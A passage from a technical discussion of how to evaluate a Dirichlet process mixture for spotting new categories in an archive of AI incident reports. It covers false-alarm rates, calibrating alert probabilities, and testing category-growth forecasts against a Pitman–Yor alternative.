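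The garbled translation gets its own cluster under both versions of the mixture, but it doesn't trigger an alert because the cluster has only one report. If the team also read single-report clusters, the one-pass version would find the hidden category one report earlier, but it would also raise one false alarm in 50 records, or 20 per thousand.

Fifty records are far too few to measure that rate. Even if a team found no false clusters, it would need about 1,500 ordinary records to be 95% confident that the true rate was below two per thousand. *RiskNet* (2026) is a larger source, with 264,776 news reports grouped into 54,386 incidents. The grouping is automatic, however, and some of the 29.8% of incidents with only one report may be duplicates that it missed.

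### What result would favour the Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process mixture would be worth using if it needed fewer hidden records than both density clustering and the "Other" bin, with the same reading budget and no more false clusters. One category is not enough to show this. If the mixture were only as good as another method, it would still come out ahead in at least nine of 12 categories about 7% of the time, and in at least ten about 2% of the time. Ten of 12 would be reasonable evidence, provided that the categories include variants of old schemes as well as obviously different ones.

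The mixture's advantage should also remain when every method uses the same summaries and embeddings. Cluster sizes and α added little to DP-BOA's accuracy in the tests by Gu and colleagues, so a better embedding could easily explain a large gain. If the mixture does equally well without cluster sizes and α, the gain comes from the kernel or the features.

The model's probabilities should be checked separately, against how often people confirm its alerts. If the model raises 40 alerts, each with a 70% probability of being a real new category, people should confirm about 28. Anything from 22 to 34 would be unsurprising if the alerts are independent. If people confirm only 15, the probabilities are too high, and the model loses its main advantage over simpler methods.

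A team can use the same archive to test the forecast of how many categories will appear. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that the number of named failure modes in one area of use grows logarithmically, but notes that nobody has yet measured the curve. As an alternative, it considers a power law with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to a Pitman–Yor discount in the same range. To compare the two, the team can draw random samples of 100, 200, 400 and 800 records and count the confirmed categories in each. Under the Dirichlet process, each doubling should add about the same number of categories. If each doubling adds more than the last, the Pitman–Yor process is the better choice.

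The mixture has no obvious advantage on severe records, because extreme-value methods and a direct severity check on arrival handle those. The replay of past records should therefore be run twice for every method, first with the severity check on and then with it off, to count how many severe reports each method would have missed without it.
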